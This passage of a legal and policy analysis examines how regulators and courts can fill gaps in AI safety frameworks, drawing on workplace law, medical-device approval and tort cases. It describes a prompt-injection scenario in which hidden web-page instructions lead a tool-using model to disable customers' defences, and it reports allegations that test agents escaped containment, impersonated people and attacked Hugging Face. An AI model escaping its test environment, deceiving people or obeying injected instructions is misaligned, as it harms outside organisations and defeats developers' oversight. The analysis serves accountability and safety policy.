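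The provider must justify each replacement in its report to the AI Office, so it cannot omit a measure and leave the office to prove that the omission matters. This puts the principle behind the sixth recital into effect, but only for security, and the recital alone does not excuse anyone from a measure.

The list is also a minimum, because Measure 6.2 requires appropriate security mitigations "including" those in Appendix 4, and the glossary defines "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive set that is the minimum required. Under Measure 6.1, the provider must define which attackers it intends to withstand, taking into account its models' current and likely future capabilities. If those attackers could use a new kind of attack that none of the listed measures would stop, the provider has to defend against it.

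### The general duty clause in American workplaces

The United States has used a broad duty to fill gaps in safety rules since 1970. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires each employer to keep its workplace free from "recognized hazards" that cause or are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Writing for a federal appeals court in *TCP Specialists, LLC v. Secretary of Labor*, Henderson (2026) called the clause a "gap-filler".

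Specific standards take priority over the clause. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the act, explained in a letter in its *Standard Interpretations* (1979) that it uses the clause only where no specific standard applies to the hazard. An employer that complies with a specific standard counts as complying with the clause for the hazard that standard covers. Safety+Health's *The General Duty Clause* adds that, under OSHA's manual for inspectors, the agency cannot use the clause to demand more than an existing standard requires, such as a lower exposure limit for a chemical than the standard sets.

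To prove a violation, the government must show that:

1. an activity or condition in the workplace presented a hazard to an employee;
2. the employer or its industry recognised the hazard;
3. the hazard caused, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm;
4. there was a feasible way to eliminate or materially reduce it.

Henderson's case concerned an accident at a Texas gas well in December 2022. TCP, a contractor, had three employees there, lowering tools into the well. The pressure rose, and another contractor's supervisor opened a valve to release it without checking that a second valve was shut. The surge burst a corroded pipe, which struck several people. Two workers from other companies died, and one TCP employee went to hospital.

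TCP had not supplied the pipe or operated the valve. The government cited TCP because its employees were standing unnecessarily close, and proposed two precautions, tying down the pipe and setting a buffer zone. An administrative judge rejected tying down the pipe because TCP had no authority to do that at the site, but he accepted the buffer zone. An expert testified that the industry routinely kept people 100 feet away during similar operations, TCP's own expert agreed that this would have reduced the risk, and nobody beyond that distance was hurt. The penalty was $6,250, and the appeals court upheld it in June 2026.

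TCP also argued that the clause was too vague to give it fair notice. Henderson answered that notice is rarely a problem if the hazard was preventable and a reasonably prudent employer in the industry would have known that the precaution was required. A TCP supervisor had testified that he knew a pipe could burst and whip around during this operation.

Two rules from the case would make gap-filling in AI more disciplined. First, the government must define a hazard as the thing that could hurt people, not as the absence of the precaution it wants. In the invented case, a regulator would have to show that a model able to hack could reach live networks from the test machines, because calling the lack of isolation a hazard would assume that isolation was required. Second, the government must identify something the employer controlled. A developer that gives a dangerous model to an outside tester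 may not control the tester's machines, but it does control whether it hands over the model and on what conditions.

The comparison is weakest on recognition and feasibility. TCP's industry had long experience of burst pipes and a standard 100-foot zone for avoiding them. AI developers have few equivalents, so a regulator would often have to rely on what the particular developer knew. The clause also has more legal force than the Code's recitals, because Congress enacted it as a duty with penalties, while a recital only helps to interpret duties that exist elsewhere.

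### General principles in international law

International courts can also draw on general principles. Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice directs the court to apply treaties, custom and "the general principles of law recognized by civilized nations". The jurists who drafted this provision in 1920, for the court's predecessor, included general principles largely so that judges could still decide a case that no treaty or custom covered. These principles include good faith and the duty to repair unlawfully caused harm. Legal systems must already recognise a principle for it to qualify, so judges are not supposed to invent them.

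The *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949 shows how such reasoning can produce a specific duty. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, but the convention on warning ships about mines applied only in wartime. The court relied instead on general principles, including elementary considerations of humanity, and held that Albania should have warned the ships. It reached this holding without needing to decide whether Albania should also have cleared the mines. By similar reasoning, a developer that learns its model has entered a stranger's network should at least warn the owner, even if its framework doesn't mention warnings.

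The Martens clause first appeared in the preamble to the 1899 Hague convention on the laws of war. It provides that in cases the rules do not cover, people remain protected by principles derived from custom, the laws of humanity and the public conscience. Its main effect is that a government cannot argue that a weapon must be lawful because no treaty mentions it. In its nuclear weapons opinion, the International Court of Justice affirmed that the clause still applies and called it an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. But the court still could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in extreme self-defence, so the clause can prevent a treaty's silence from being treated as permission without settling what the law requires.

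### When two principles conflict

Critics of this method say that principles are vague enough to justify any result, so a regulator can choose the result first and then find a principle for it. Cases where two principles conflict are a good test of this objection.

The history of the general duty clause gives the critics some support. After a killer whale killed a trainer during a show, the government cited SeaWorld under the clause. A federal appeals court upheld the citation in an opinion by Judge Rogers (2014), so SeaWorld had to keep trainers and whales apart with barriers or a minimum distance. Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that Congress knew about the dangers of football and the circus when it passed the act and gave no hint that it was letting an agency remake those activities. Protecting workers thus conflicted with leaving people free to do inherently dangerous work.

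Eleven years later, in *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), OSHA provisionally accepted the dissent and proposed to stop citing employers for hazards that are inseparable from a performance or profession. The Economic Policy Institute's *EPI comment on OSHA's "Interpretation of the General Duty Clause" proposed rule* opposed the change. The clause's wording had not changed since 1970, so it evidently allowed both results.

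But the disagreement concerns a small part of what the clause covers. OSHA estimates that the proposal would affect only about 1,500 workers. The proposal also keeps a test that a court can apply, since an employer is exempt only if removing the hazard would fundamentally alter the activity. Adding a buffer zone at a gas well would not fundamentally alter the work there. Even on Kavanaugh's view, an AI developer would have to isolate its machines during a hacking test, because attacking a dummy network would still serve the test's purpose.

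Courts disagreed in a similar way in a European dispute about transparency. Two non-profit organisations asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The relevant law protected the commercial interests of the standards' owners unless an overriding public interest justified disclosure. A lower court found no such interest, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union found one. Its reasons included the Commission's central role in producing these standards and the presumption of conformity that products gain by following them. The court could have decided either way, but its reasons limit what later courts can do. They support access to documents with legal effects, but would not help someone who wanted a company's trade secrets.

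The Code's own principles also conflict. Outside evaluators need access to versions of a model with few safeguards, but good security means giving as few people as possible access to anything sensitive. A provider would defeat the purpose of outside evaluation if it cited security to refuse all access, and the purpose of the security measures if it sent evaluators a copy of the model's weights without precautions. It could satisfy both principles by letting evaluators who have passed background checks work on its premises, or by giving them remote access through a secure connection. The provider should be free to choose among measures that satisfy both.

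Sometimes no available measure satisfies both principles. Suppose the only filter that stops a model from helping with biological weapons also blocks vaccine research. The sixth recital encourages methods that reduce biological risk without unduly reducing benefits to medicine. But Measure 4.2 lets a provider proceed only if the risk is acceptable, and a recital cannot override that requirement. If the risk is unacceptable without the filter, the provider has to keep the filter until someone develops a more precise one.

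The objection succeeds on the question of how much risk is acceptable. Signatories set their own criteria under Measure 4.1 and have to justify them, but the Code contains no number. One provider might accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster and another only 1 in 10,000. A regulator can use the recitals to criticise a threshold that was set without reasons or without regard to the available evidence. But if both providers have given serious reasons, the principles don't determine which number is right, and a regulator that imposed one would be making its own policy choice.

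## Filling a gap by analogy

Principles don't settle whether a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster is acceptable, but a regulator can sometimes infer the answer from a decision the developer has already made. Suppose a company's framework limits the yearly chance of a biological accident that kills a thousand people to 1 in 10,000, but sets no limit for chemical accidents. The company would need a good reason to accept ten times that risk for a chemical accident of the same size. This is reasoning by analogy, or applying a rule for a case the standard covers to a similar case it doesn't. When no accounting standard covers a transaction, accounting rules put analogy ahead of general concepts.

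### The steps

Edward Levi, a legal scholar who later became US attorney general, described the method in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). Judges notice that two cases are alike, state the rule behind the first, and apply it to the second. Sunstein's *Analogical Reasoning* (2021) divides the process more finely and treats finding the principle that explains the first case as the hardest part. For a gap in a safety standard, the steps are:

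1. Find a similar case that the standard covers.
2. State why the standard treats that case as it does.
3. Check whether the same reason holds in the new case.
4. Look for differences that matter, either to that reason or to the cost of following the rule.
5. If there are none, carry the rule over, but no further than the reason supports.

Suppose the framework in the invented case has no rule about testing models but does require staff to examine malware only on machines with no outside connection. The likely reason is that malware can spread to other people's systems without anyone sending it there. A model with advanced hacking ability can do the same, so the reason applies to it too. Criminals write malware to do harm, while the company had no such aim for its model, but this difference hardly matters to the firm that lost its records. Another difference is that isolation makes a model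 test less realistic, but a dummy network would keep that loss small. The rule therefore carries over, and the company should isolate its test machines.

Reasoning from the framework's purpose also supported isolation. The analogy also shows that the company had already accepted this precaution for a similar danger, so it can't easily argue that isolation is unreasonable or unheard of.

The result depends on the starting case. If the regulator had started from the promise to put misuse safeguards in place before deployment, the analogy would have failed at the third step, because the test had no customers. Pima Open's textbook chapter *Module 5* quotes Sunstein's warning that two cases "are always different from each other along some dimensions". Anyone drawing an analogy therefore has to decide which differences are relevant.

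Sceptics argue that comparing cases adds nothing, because judges need a principle to tell which similarities matter, and that principle then decides the new case alone. Sherwin (1999), in *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law*, defends the method for its practical benefits rather than its logic. Comparing cases gives judges plenty of data, draws on the work of many earlier judges, corrects a tendency to discount past decisions, and keeps legal change gradual. These benefits are smaller for AI standards, since there are few past decisions to compare and gradual change can be too slow for models that improve within months. But a regulator that has to start from an existing rule is still less free to invent a duty for a company it dislikes.

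The principle is also easier to state than it may seem, because it doesn't have to be deep. In his Tanner Lectures, Sunstein argues that people who disagree about basic values can still reach "incompletely theorized agreements" on particular cases. A developer and a regulator may never agree on how far the state should control AI research, but both can accept that software able to spread by itself should be kept on isolated machines.

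Expertise affects which similarities people see, as Schauer and Spellman discuss in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*. A lawyer might notice that the company had not released the model, while a security engineer might notice that the test machines could reach the internet. A regulator should hear from both before choosing which case to reason from.

### From a lesser risk to a greater one

An analogy is strongest when the new case has more of whatever justified the rule. If staff must isolate a program that exploits one known software flaw, they have even more reason to isolate a model that can discover new ones. Lawyers call this an argument *a fortiori*, or "from the stronger".

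Extending a rule from a smaller risk to a greater one works only if the reason for the rule gets stronger as the risk increases. For example, a framework might require a company to publish every minor flaw in its model so that users can work around it. A flaw that lets anyone extract instructions for making nerve gas is a much greater risk, but publishing it immediately would help attackers.

The argument also gives only a minimum. A model that can find new software flaws might find one in its isolation, so isolation that is adequate for malware may be too weak for the model. The argument can't override a deliberate exclusion either. For example, someone who thinks biological risks are worse than cyber risks can't use that belief to add misalignment safeguards to the biology entry in OpenAI's table.

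### Why criminal courts don't punish by analogy

In 1899, Germany's highest court held that tapping someone else's electricity was not theft, because the criminal code defined theft as taking a "thing" and electricity was not one. The similarity to theft was obvious, but the court left the gap to the legislature, which made the conduct a crime the following year. In 1921, the Dutch Supreme Court reached the opposite result in the case of a dentist who had tampered with his meter, holding that electricity was a "good" that a person could steal. Officially this was interpretation, not analogy, but the two cases show how hard it can be to distinguish them.

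The law restricts analogy against the accused partly to give people fair notice and partly because legislatures, not judges, should create crimes. The restriction also protects people from governments. In 1935, Nazi Germany changed its criminal code to let judges punish an act by analogy to an existing crime if the act deserved punishment according to "sound popular feeling". The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court provides that the definition of a crime "shall not be extended by analogy".

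It is less clear whether the same restraint should apply to civil fines. A company can't go to prison, usually has lawyers to warn it about doubtful cases, and may look for loopholes. But fines can be very large. Under the EU AI Act, a developer with annual revenue of €20 billion could owe €600 million at 3% of turnover. Classifying that fine as civil doesn't make it any fairer to impose without warning.

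American courts have applied part of the restraint to civil penalties. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its rules on toxic chemicals but set aside a $25,000 fine because the rules had not given the company fair warning of that reading. That case concerned an unclear rule, and a company gets even less warning when a rule is applied by analogy to conduct outside its words.

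The distinction between punishing past conduct and preventing future accidents therefore makes sense for analogy too. A regulator with the power to order preventive measures could use the malware rule to require isolation in future, but not to fine the company for the earlier test.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 of the Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, turns analogy into a formal procedure. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular systemic risk, the developer can skip some of the checks on that risk. The developer both makes the comparison and benefits from it, so it has a reason to overlook differences, whereas a judge who draws an analogy is supposed to be neutral.

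The developer no longer needs to have independent outside evaluators test the model for that risk, or give them free access to it after release. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the comparison succeeds for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can stop sending the AI Office an updated report every six months. It must still run its own evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

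A model can serve as the reference if:

- it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its report;
- the developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

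The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different scenario in which the harm could happen.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer can disregard minor increases that don't materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards would foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

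The developer must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty about the scores, the known differences and the reference itself. If each score could be off by two points, a new model with the same score as its reference could actually be four points better. The developer could repeat the tests to reduce the error, or require the new model to score clearly lower than the reference.

If the reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it skipped. That is a long time if the reference turned out to be dangerous, but other duties apply sooner. A serious incident involving the reference or another similar model is one reason to update the new model's report within a reasonable time. The developer also must not keep the new model in use if its risks are no longer acceptable.

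### A model that passes on its scores but fails on its tools

Suppose a developer wants to skip outside testing for cyber offence. The scores below are invented.

| | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 71 | 70 |
| Programming | 64 | 64 |
| Finding software flaws | 38 | 37 |
| Access to tools | None; it answers questions in a chat window | It reads web pages and changes security settings in customers' cloud accounts |

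If the gaps are wide enough to satisfy the safety margin, the new model meets the second condition, because none of its scores is higher. But it fails the first condition, because it makes a materially different attack scenario possible. With the reference model, a criminal who asks for help still has to carry out the attack. With the new model, the criminal could hide instructions in a web page. Any copy of the model that reads the page might follow them and switch off a customer's defences, so one page could expose thousands of companies. This attack requires little hacking skill from the criminal and no increase in the model's own hacking skill.

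Giving the model its tools won't change its score if the benchmark consists of puzzles about software flaws and none involves a customer's account. This answers an objection the developer could raise, that properly designed benchmarks would have revealed the problem because the Code requires evaluations to match the tools a model is expected to have.

The third condition offers less certain protection. It lists capabilities, propensities and safeguards, but the Code classes access to tools as an "affordance". The developer might argue that new tools are not one of the listed differences, although the words about other reasonable grounds should still cover them. The developer also cannot rely on a chat-only version of the new model, because the Code compares single versions and treats versions with different tools as different.

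If the new model fails the comparison, outside evaluators have to test it for cyber offence. Failing alone doesn't show that the model is too dangerous to release. The model could still qualify as similarly safe for biological weapons if its tools make no difference to that risk.

### Ten small steps

Suppose a developer treats a one-point increase on a cyber benchmark as minor. Model 0 underwent the full assessment and scores 60. Model 1 scores 61 and qualifies by comparison with Model 0, Model 2 scores 62 and qualifies by comparison with Model 1, and so on until Model 10, which scores 70. The developer never had to justify the full ten-point increase, which would not count as minor.

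The risk can grow faster than the score. If each point raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 8%, ten points multiply it by 1.08¹⁰, or about 2.2. If the developer had to compare every model with Model 0, the tolerated increase could never exceed one point.

The Code allows this chain only if Model 1 can be a reference. On the better reading it can't, and the developer must compare Model 2 with Model 0. Because Model 1 was not on the market before July 2025, it can be a reference only if it has completed the full assessment. The developer could argue that it has, because the Code excused it from outside evaluation and it did everything else. But the six-month rule requires a model in this position to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts of the full" assessment if its reference fails. This implies that the exempted parts still belong to the full assessment, so Model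 1 has not completed it. The Code's recital on purposive interpretation also supports this reading, because a chain would let risk grow without outside checks.

The Code doesn't state this outright, so a developer could build a chain in good faith. A developer could also remove the doubt by stating the rule in its own framework. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies that follow the Code, has a section on similarly safe or safer models where the rule would fit.

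Even if the Code allowed chains, the developer would still have to decide whether each model's risks were acceptable, so drift would weaken outside checking more than the developer's own limits. A developer can legitimately make Model 5 the reference for later models if it goes through the full assessment, including outside evaluation, and its risks are acceptable.

Courts have sometimes improved the law through a chain of small steps. One of Levi's main examples begins with the rule that a manufacturer owed no duty of care to people who had not bought from it directly. New York's courts made an exception for mislabelled poison in 1852, and later applied it to a scaffold and a coffee urn. In 1916, they applied it to a car with a defective wheel, and Judge Benjamin Cardozo openly stated a broader rule for any product that would be dangerous if carelessly made. Unlike the developer of Model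 10, he reviewed the whole chain and gave reasons for where it had led.

### Medical devices approved by comparison

The United States has long admitted nearly all medical devices to its market through chains of comparison. Under a route called 510(k), a manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. According to the FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate.

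A device that the FDA cleared by comparison can itself be the predicate for a later device. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a chain that ended in 2008 with a test for finding where in the body a cancer began. The test's predicate was software from 2005 that helps diagnose autoimmune diseases, and that software's predicate was a 1995 system for detecting illegal drugs. All three use a computer to compare samples with a database. Critics call this drift "predicate creep".

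In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) traced the predicates of all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. For the 74 with usable records, the typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors, spread over an average of seven generations. They traced 52 of the 74 back to meshes sold before 1976, when manufacturers did not yet have to prove that a device was safe and effective. For the other 22, earlier records were missing. Twelve of the 74, or 16%, descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. This doesn't show that the newer meshes inherited the flaws, and Zargar and Carr acknowledge that such inheritance is hard to measure.

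In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied 156 devices that had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They identified predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Devices descended from recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a later Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

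*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) found a smaller effect using a much larger sample and a broader definition of recall. Of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, 11.4% had a recall by the end of 2020. The probability of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls, but fewer than 1% of devices had such predicates. Devices with older predicates had slightly fewer recalls, possibly because a longer record makes a predicate's problems easier to see. AI developers would usually compare a new model with one that is only months old and so has a short record.

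In a statement published by The Hill, the FDA replied that it takes steps to keep a device off the market if its predicate was recalled and the new device doesn't fix the cause. *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk* (Herper, 2023) reports that the agency also cited fewer than 150 recalls in five years, against more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the route. These figures suggest that serious recalls are rare, although the 120,000 seems to cover much more than five years. They don't bear on the finding that a recalled predicate makes a new device's recall more likely.

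There are better reasons for caution about cause and effect. An expert quoted by RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory professionals, pointed out that a recall may result from a change made after clearance that had nothing to do with the predicate. Recall rates also depend partly on how dangerous a type of device is. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that devices that went through premarket approval, the FDA's stricter route for riskier devices, had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices. Matched controls reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

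In its 2023 guidance, the FDA recommended that manufacturers avoid predicates with design-related recalls. The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA still labelled it a draft in March 2026. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 50 of the 141 main predicates for the AI-based devices that the agency cleared by comparison with predicates in 2024 did not use AI.

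| | 510(k) route | Appendix 2 of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of a successful comparison | Permission to sell the device | Fewer outside checks on a particular risk |
| Can a product accepted by comparison be the next reference? | Yes | Probably not, until it completes the full assessment |
| References exempt from full assessment | Devices sold before 28 May 1976 | Models on the market before July 2025 |
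| Effect of a problem with the reference | A voluntary recall doesn't disqualify it, and devices already cleared can stay on sale unless the FDA acts | The developer has six months to find another reference or complete the skipped steps |

The exemption for older products should matter less for AI than it has for surgical meshes. A new frontier model will usually outscore anything released before July 2025, so it can't qualify by comparison with those models. A smaller new model might qualify, and then neither model would need outside testing for that risk. To prevent this, the AI Office would have to show reasonable grounds to believe that the older model's risks are unacceptable, or that the newer model's risks are materially higher.

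## What general law demands where the standard says nothing

Sometimes neither purpose nor analogy produces a duty under the standard. The company in the invented case may then have fully followed its framework, but the hospital supplier can still sue it. Negligence, nuisance, consumer protection and computer misuse law apply to AI developers as they do to other businesses, and none of them depends on what "deploys" means.

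The table gives a simplified version of the American tests, using California's rules where states differ.

| Area of law | What the person suing must show | Main difficulty in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the loss | Whether wiped records count as damaged property |
| Public nuisance | The company's conduct interferes substantially and unreasonably with a right that the public shares | The test harmed one firm, so the case depends on the danger to others |
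| Consumer protection | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | Whether the company had told the public anything about its tests |
| Computer misuse | Someone knowingly or intentionally entered a computer without permission | Nobody at the company meant the model to escape |

Computer misuse law is a poor fit for a hacking incident caused by a model. The federal statute covers a person who "intentionally" gains unauthorised access, and California's covers one who does so "knowingly". Engineers who started a test without expecting the model to escape did neither, and a model is not a person who can commit an offence. The case against the company would be much stronger if the engineers learned that the model was inside the supplier's network and let it continue.

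Negligence fits better but does not cover every loss. In 2019, the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a gas leak could not recover lost income from the gas company, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. The supplier would therefore have to persuade a court that its records were property. A hospital that lost income because its deliveries stopped would probably recover nothing.

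European law has a similar limit. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, covers software and requires no proof of fault. But only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes damage to data used for professional purposes. A European supplier would have to rely on national negligence law.

### Reasonable care and industry practice

A developer accused of negligence will often answer that its competitors do the same. American courts have treated this as an incomplete defence since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of them. Most tug companies did not supply radio receivers, and neither tug had a working one, but other tugs on the route had heard the forecasts and taken shelter.

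Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, held the tugs' owners liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Receivers were cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug towing a long line of barges could do little once a storm arrived.

AI developers may be lagging in the same way. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, notes that METR and similar organisations have testified to Congress about how developers control models under test. Many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the model, or on prompts that tell it how to behave. A developer that did only this could not defeat a negligence claim just by showing that it was common practice. But the plaintiff would still have to identify a better precaution that was available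 at the time. The plaintiff could point to isolated machines or staff who respond to alarms, but not to a method of training models never to attempt an attack, because no reliable one exists.

Hand later suggested a way to decide how much care is enough. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B < P × L. If the precaution would reduce the risk but not remove it, P is the reduction in probability.

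Suppose isolating the test machines costs $4 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an escape from 10% to 2%. If an average escape costs outsiders $60 million, isolation prevents an expected loss of $4.8 million a year (8% of $60 million), so reasonable care requires it. If the average loss is below $50 million, isolation costs more than the loss it prevents, and the formula does not require it. The loss should include harm to everyone the model might have harmed, not only the supplier it happened to reach. Nobody yet has good data on how likely escapes are or how much they cost outsiders, so in practice a jury would judge whether the company had taken the danger seriously.

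### Compliance as evidence of care

A developer might also argue that it did everything the safety standard required. Under the usual American rule, summarised in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, complying with a statute is evidence of care but does not prevent a finding that the defendant should have done more, because legislatures usually write safety rules as minimums.

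In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), though, the California Supreme Court decided that complying with federal rules was enough. A mother who could read only Spanish gave her baby aspirin from a package with warnings in English, and the baby developed a severe illness that the label warned about. Federal rules required the warnings in English and let the manufacturer decide whether to add other languages. The court held that the manufacturer had no duty to warn in Spanish, because lawmakers and regulators had considered when to require other languages and were better placed than a court to decide.

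The difference between a gap and a deliberate exclusion therefore also matters in negligence law. If a legislature has considered a particular precaution and chosen not to require it, a court may accept that choice. SB 53 gives developers little basis for such a defence about test machines, because it lets them choose their own measures. Compliance with a company's own framework is also weaker evidence of care than compliance with an independent regulator's rule.

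Breaking its own framework can count against a developer in court even if no safety statute makes the framework binding. California courts admit a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A published promise may also support a claim of negligent undertaking, which covers people who volunteer to protect others and then do it carelessly. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists this claim alongside ordinary negligence and product liability. To succeed on it, the hospital supplier would generally have to show that the company's carelessness increased the danger or that someone had relied on the promise. Reliance would be difficult to show if neither the supplier nor anyone protecting it had read the framework.

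### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued under general law on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and allows for up to 100 more. It concerns an incident in July in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and, according to IBTimes UK, involved about 700 agents. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

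Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI should have expected this. He says it knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, but deliberately tested them without the protections it puts on released models. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state also cites incidents involving software repositories, foreign government databases and OpenAI's own internal systems.

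OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have harmed nobody outside the company.

These are allegations, and no court had ruled on them when IBTimes UK reported the filing. OpenAI has acknowledged the attack itself. In a statement the Associated Press quotes, it said it had since strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

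Bonta and OpenAI also disagree about how open the company has been. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. In a lawsuit, the state can ask a judge to order the company to hand over evidence, which could reveal more about the incidents than the summaries developers must send under SB 53.

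The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. Neither the title page nor the introduction mentions SB 53. The introduction does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a claim under SB 53, but Bonta uses the allegation there to argue that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

By leaving out SB 53, the state avoids having to prove that the incident involved catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, or what OpenAI's framework required, which was contentious in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The omission is not evidence that OpenAI complied with SB 53.

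### Unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and any one of these grounds is enough. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a LessWrong post, summarizes the complaint and describes how the state uses each ground.

The "unlawful" branch lets the state treat a business's breach of another law as a violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Here, the state relies on public nuisance law. It could rely on SB 53 in the same way, but it would then have to prove a breach of SB 53.

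Under the "fraudulent" branch, the state must show that a practice is likely to deceive the public. It need not prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI could reply that words like "robust" are too vague to be false, but a court could check a claim of constant oversight against the company's records.

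The state also counts the agents' own deception, such as impersonating people to get into other systems, as a fraudulent practice by OpenAI. This claim is harder to establish, because no employee chose to deceive anyone. A court might hold the company responsible for what its software did, or might decide that a business practice requires a human decision.

The "unfair" branch is the broadest and least certain. Vinyas describes the state's theory as a failure to match safeguards to the level of risk. In cases that don't involve competitors, some California courts weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others require the plaintiff to tie the unfairness to a policy in a specific law. Under the second approach, the Legislature's finding in SB 53 that safety depends partly on developers taking due care could help the state.

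The public nuisance claim also involves weighing harm against usefulness. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe tests put so many companies, public bodies and people online at risk that the tests' value to society cannot justify them. OpenAI will presumably answer that developers use testing to discover dangerous abilities before release. The state can accept this and still win, because it objects only to testing without adequate containment.

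Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld an order requiring three companies to pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing the danger. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI acted "knowingly" fits that decision. But in 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the marketing of opioids.

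Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it return money or profits gained through the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, because it counted misleading materials separately. Whether the order to change how OpenAI tests its models matters more than the penalties could therefore depend on how the court defines a violation.

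### The difference between not forbidding and permitting

OpenAI could argue that California already decided how to regulate frontier developers in SB 53, which does not expressly require monitoring during tests, and that a court should not add that requirement under a general law. The California Supreme Court considered this kind of argument in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999).

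One of the two companies licensed to provide mobile phone service in Los Angeles was selling handsets below cost to win subscribers. Businesses that depended on selling handsets could not match its prices. A statute prohibited below-cost sales made to injure competitors, but the trial judge found that the company had no such purpose. The California Supreme Court held that the company's rivals could still argue that the sales were unfair. The court distinguished a law that does not make conduct unlawful from a law that makes the conduct lawful. For example, the statute that defines robbery does not make murder unlawful, but it does not make murder lawful either.

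The decision also protects defendants. If the Legislature has permitted conduct, or has considered a situation and concluded that nobody should be able to sue over it, courts cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to override that choice, a limit the court called a "safe harbor". A provision allowing developers to test models on isolated machines without monitoring would probably create a safe harbor for that kind of test.

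SB 53 contains no such provision. Its duties apply in addition to those under other laws, so a developer that fully complies with SB 53 can still be liable for negligence, nuisance or unfair competition.

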